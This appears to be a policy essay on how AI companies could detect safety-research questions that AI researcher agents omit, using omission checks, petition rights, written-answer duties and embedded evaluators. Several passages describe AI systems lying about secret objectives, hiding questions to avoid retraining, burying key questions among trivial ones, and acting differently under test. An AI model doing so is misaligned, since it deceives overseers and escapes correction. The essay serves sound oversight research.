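### Asking what it left out

The company can also ask the AI researcher which questions it considered and left out, and why. The AI researcher may lie, but Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that training can make lying less likely. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and retrained models ordinary tasks with a secret objective, such as booking flights on only one airline despite the cost,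 and told them to keep the objective confidential. The original model always denied having a secret objective, while the retrained model almost always admitted it and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't.

The retrained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, but it was no less likely to carry out the secret objective.

This is promising for detecting deliberate omission, because an AI researcher that had decided to hide a question would know about it. But the model in the experiment could read its secret objective in its instructions. It might be less able to report a bias acquired in training, and it could not report a question that had never occurred to it. If an AI researcher with this kind of training says it left nothing out, that is some evidence that it did not knowingly hide a question, but little evidence that the plan is complete.

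The form of the question also matters. Fox and colleagues tested whether language models could notice when a medical note left out a fact from the consultation. The models saw the transcript and scored both a complete note and a copy with one fact missing. Across eight versions of the test, they gave the incomplete note a lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They gave notes with added or altered facts a lower score 79% to 94% of the time. *AbsenceBench* (2025) also found that models were poor at noticing missing text, but did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap.

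In the study of medical notes, rewording the request did not make the models useful at detecting omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two methods that did this flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

A company could therefore ask the AI researcher to list what the release decision depends on, such as who will use the model and how long its tasks will last, and then to say which planned question covers each item. Items without a question would be easy to see, and if many of them also lacked a benchmark, that could expose a bias toward questions that have benchmarks. But the medical notes could be checked against a transcript, and a release decision has no such record, so the check would miss long tasks if the AI researcher left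 them off the list.

The company can check some of the AI researcher's answers against company records. Suppose the AI says it never considered whether the model can tell when it is being tested, but the AI had discussed that question in two drafts. The answer and the drafts together are stronger evidence of concealment than either would be alone. The company should still find out whether the copy that answered had access to those drafts.

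## Would keeping the choice of questions in human hands solve the problem?

A company could have its own staff choose the questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do, instead of letting an AI choose them and then looking for omissions. The staff would then be responsible for the agenda, but they could choose only among questions they know about. Outsiders could fill some of the gaps if they had a right to put a question on the agenda, or at least to get a written answer to it before a release.

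### Reserving the choice for people

A person who picks the questions can explain the choice and take the blame if it was a bad one. Human staff also have no reason to avoid a question because its answer might lead the company to retrain the AI researcher. Some choices depend more on values than on research skill, such as whether to spend a month studying scams that cost many people a little money or a rare failure that could kill someone. Leaving the choice to people is also practical, since in the two Anthropic projects people chose the problems and AI systems still did most of the work.

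The person choosing may still see very few of the options. Suppose an AI researcher thinks of 200 possible projects and gives the head of research a shortlist of ten, from which she picks three. The full list would have allowed 1,313,400 combinations of three, but the shortlist allows only 120. She keeps her formal authority, but the AI researcher has already ruled out more than 99.99% of the possible agendas. She could write her own list before seeing the shortlist, but if she keeps up with the field by reading an AI system's summaries, her list may have some of the same gaps.

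The amount of work is another obstacle. If 100 AI researchers each finish two studies a day, and each study suggests five further questions, the staff will receive 1,000 questions a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take more than four people their whole working day. The company would probably ask an AI system to sort the questions, which would return much of the choice to AI. It could reserve only the large decisions for people, but small tasks also involve choosing which questions to ask.

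### What human agendas leave out

People also left gaps in the research agenda before AI systems did much research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research.

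They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Only about 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' (217 of 3,578) dealt with any of these. Six company papers and 16 university papers covered behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy. None of them covered addiction or the relationships people form with AI systems, although families had already sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

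The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI. Only about 16% of those papers concerned safety or reliability, so the figure would probably be higher as a share of safety research alone. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. Companies may also have studied these risks privately, since Strauss and colleagues note that they increasingly keep findings to themselves. The study is better evidence about the public research agenda than about all the questions the companies asked.

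Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to concern about catastrophic future risks, which directs attention to the model and away from how people use it. But universities' share was almost as low, even though they don't sell chatbots. Access to data may explain some of this, because companies hold the records of how people use their systems and outside researchers see little of them. Strauss and colleagues also point out that tests built from labelled examples are limited to what researchers already know how to measure. Both obstacles would remain if a company reserved the choice of questions for its staff, and the staff would still have their own reasons not to look for problems with a product.

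### A right to force a question onto the agenda

*Discharge Procedure in the House* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the discharge petition, which members of the U.S. House of Representatives can use to seek a vote on a bill that a committee won't release. Any member can file a petition once the bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days, which are roughly the days on which the House meets. If 218 of the 435 members sign, the petition waits another seven legislative days. A signer can then announce a motion to take the bill from the committee, and the Speaker must schedule the motion within two legislative days. The House debates it for 20 minutes and votes.

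In a column reproduced by the Dreier Roundtable, Don Wolfensberger reports that the House adopted only 26 of the 563 discharge petitions that members filed between 1931 and 2002, or 4.6%. It considered another 42 by other means. Petitions have done much better recently. According to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*, members of the Congress that began in 2025 had filed 23 petitions, of which eight had reached 218 signatures and six had led the House to pass a measure. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) calls eight a record. Two more petitions later reached 218 signatures, one on a veterans' benefit bill (Roll Call, September 2026) and one on a second bill about the Epstein files (WOKV, November 2026).

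All 214 Democrats signed the November petition, along with four Republicans who were about to leave Congress. The parties were so evenly divided that the minority needed very few defectors. A rise in successful petitions under these conditions doesn't mean the procedure has become easier for a small group with an unpopular concern to use.

A petition can also work without a vote on the motion. In 2023–2024, two petitions reached 218 signatures. The House set aside the procedural resolutions they supported but passed the underlying bills by another route, and both became law. *The Discharge Rule in the House* (Beth, 2003) identifies 32 occasions since 1967 when a committee or the House acted on a bill that was the subject of a petition, or on an alternative to it. Some of these bills might have advanced anyway, so the petitions may not have caused all 32 actions. But leaders who expect to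 lose have a reason to act first, which is another case of anticipated reactions.

Acting first lets them choose a substitute. In 2025, a petition to allow some members to vote by proxy reached 218 signatures, and the House adopted an arrangement for pairing votes instead. A company petitioned to find out whether its model behaves differently when it recognizes a test could similarly check only whether the model mentions tests in its replies, which is quicker but tells us much less. House members now usually petition for a resolution setting the terms of debate as well as for the bill, which gives them some protection. People petitioning a company should likewise be able to specify what would count as an answer.

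Schattschneider, who coined the phrase "mobilization of bias", gave a reason to expect such a right to matter. In *The Semi-Sovereign People*, he argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join in. The losing side therefore has a reason to involve more people, and the winning side has a reason to keep the matter private. An engineer who doubts a safety test may lose the argument in a meeting where everyone else wants to release the model, but she might win if customers, insurers and outside scientists could take part.

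She would also have to put her name to the question. The House publishes the names of signers, and the *Industry Government Affairs Update* from Leader's Edge (2026) describes how leaders can watch a petition in real time and put pressure on members before it reaches the threshold. An employee has more to fear from a manager than most members of Congress have from the Speaker. An outside body could collect the signatures in confidence and tell the company only the number.

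A majority would be the wrong threshold for research questions. The House requires one for a discharge petition because a bill needs a majority to pass anyway. But a question nobody has raised may have occurred to only one person, and its importance doesn't depend on how many others have thought of it. A right to petition also doesn't help anyone think of a question.

### A duty to answer in writing

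A weaker right would let anyone submit a question and require the company to answer in writing before it releases the model. The company could point to evidence, promise a study, or admit that it doesn't know and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. Even a refusal would then be a recorded decision that others could dispute.

Suppose someone asks whether the model refuses criminal requests only when it recognizes a test. Writing "We have not checked" takes a moment, but managers who read it can no longer rely on a 93% refusal rate to predict how the model will respond to ordinary users. If something goes wrong, they also can't claim that nobody had thought of the problem. The rule would have to forbid vague replies, for instance by requiring each answer to name the evidence or state that there is none. If the evidence is secret, an outside evaluator could read it and confirm that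 it answers the question.

Most submissions would probably be trivial. Suppose the company receives 1,000 questions before a release, and 400 remain after it merges duplicates. If each answer takes an hour, ten people could finish in a week. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated for human research, this would cost $60,000. If missing one important question would cost $100 million, answering them all is worth the money when it has more than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of preventing such a loss. If every question required a $20,000 experiment, the total would be $8 million, and the chance of preventing the loss would have to exceed 8%. Apart from the hourly rate, these figures are invented, and they leave out losses from delay, but they show why a duty to answer every question is much easier to defend than a duty to investigate every one.

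The attention needed to review a long list of questions may matter more than the money. Staff who have dealt with 399 trivial questions may give the important one a routine reply. Suppose they recognize an important question 90% of the time on a list of 40, but only 50% of the time on a list of 400. The longer list is then better only if it is more than 1.8 times as likely to contain the question. An AI system can write thousands of questions in an afternoon, so a competitor, or an AI researcher that wanted to hide something, could bury the important one among trivial ones.

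The company could limit how many questions each person submits, without limiting their subjects. It could also combine the duty to answer with the right to petition, by giving each person's question a written answer and studying any question that has, say, 20 independent signatures or the backing of an outside evaluator. A single employee or user could then put a doubt on record, while the expensive work would be reserved for questions with further support. An independent body should judge disputes about which questions are duplicates, because the company could avoid a hard question by merging it with an easier one.

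### Who writes the evaluators' questions?

Outside evaluators might seem to have such a right already. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught incidents such as the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can ask about training and internal use as well as the final model.

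Anthropic was the first to grant this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving access and would publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, adds that six METR people have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

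The Reuters report doesn't specify who writes METR's list of questions. But people who can read internal documents and publish findings the company dislikes have a good chance of pursuing a question nobody gave them. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have much less freedom, because their investigations are narrowly scoped and they need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. With that scope, it would notice a missing question about pathogens much more easily than one about financial fraud.

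Even METR can't look at everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so "something goes unreviewed". Krell is a vendor commenting from outside, but evaluators would have as much trouble as staff getting through 1,000 questions a day.

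OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because assessors get only the access that each evaluation needs. This limit affects which questions assessors ask, as well as how well they can answer them. They must have a question before they get access, so they may never see a document that would have suggested a different one.

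Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

This resembles the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Testing claims makes it harder for a company to rely on vague assurances, but it also means the evaluation starts from the company's claims. All four claims could be true of a model that gives dangerous medical advice late in a long conversation. However, Apollo's reports will include questions it couldn't assess. This could put a missing question on the public record, though OpenAI wouldn't be obliged to respond.

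OpenAI describes these assessments as complementing its safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, a method first used in older safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), too, the developer explains why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, so OpenAI would write the first list of questions for a training run. But a safety case has an advantage over a set of separate claims, because a reviewer can object to the omission of a serious danger before the developer has made any claim about it. The main conclusion of a safety case is that the system is safe enough, so the omission is a flaw in the argument. The objection has force only if the company must answer it before training continues.

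Both companies chose their own evaluators and can end these voluntary arrangements. Illinois has made outside audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large AI developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication.

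The Illinois legislature wrote the list of broad topics. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models among them. Within those topics, the developer writes its own safety framework and updates it every year. An auditor who checks compliance can catch a developer that ignores its framework, but a developer that follows a framework with a gap in it could pass. The Act also requires a transparency report before each new or substantially modified model goes into use. Legislators could let the auditor add questions and require the developer to answer them in that report, which would make the answers due before the model's release.
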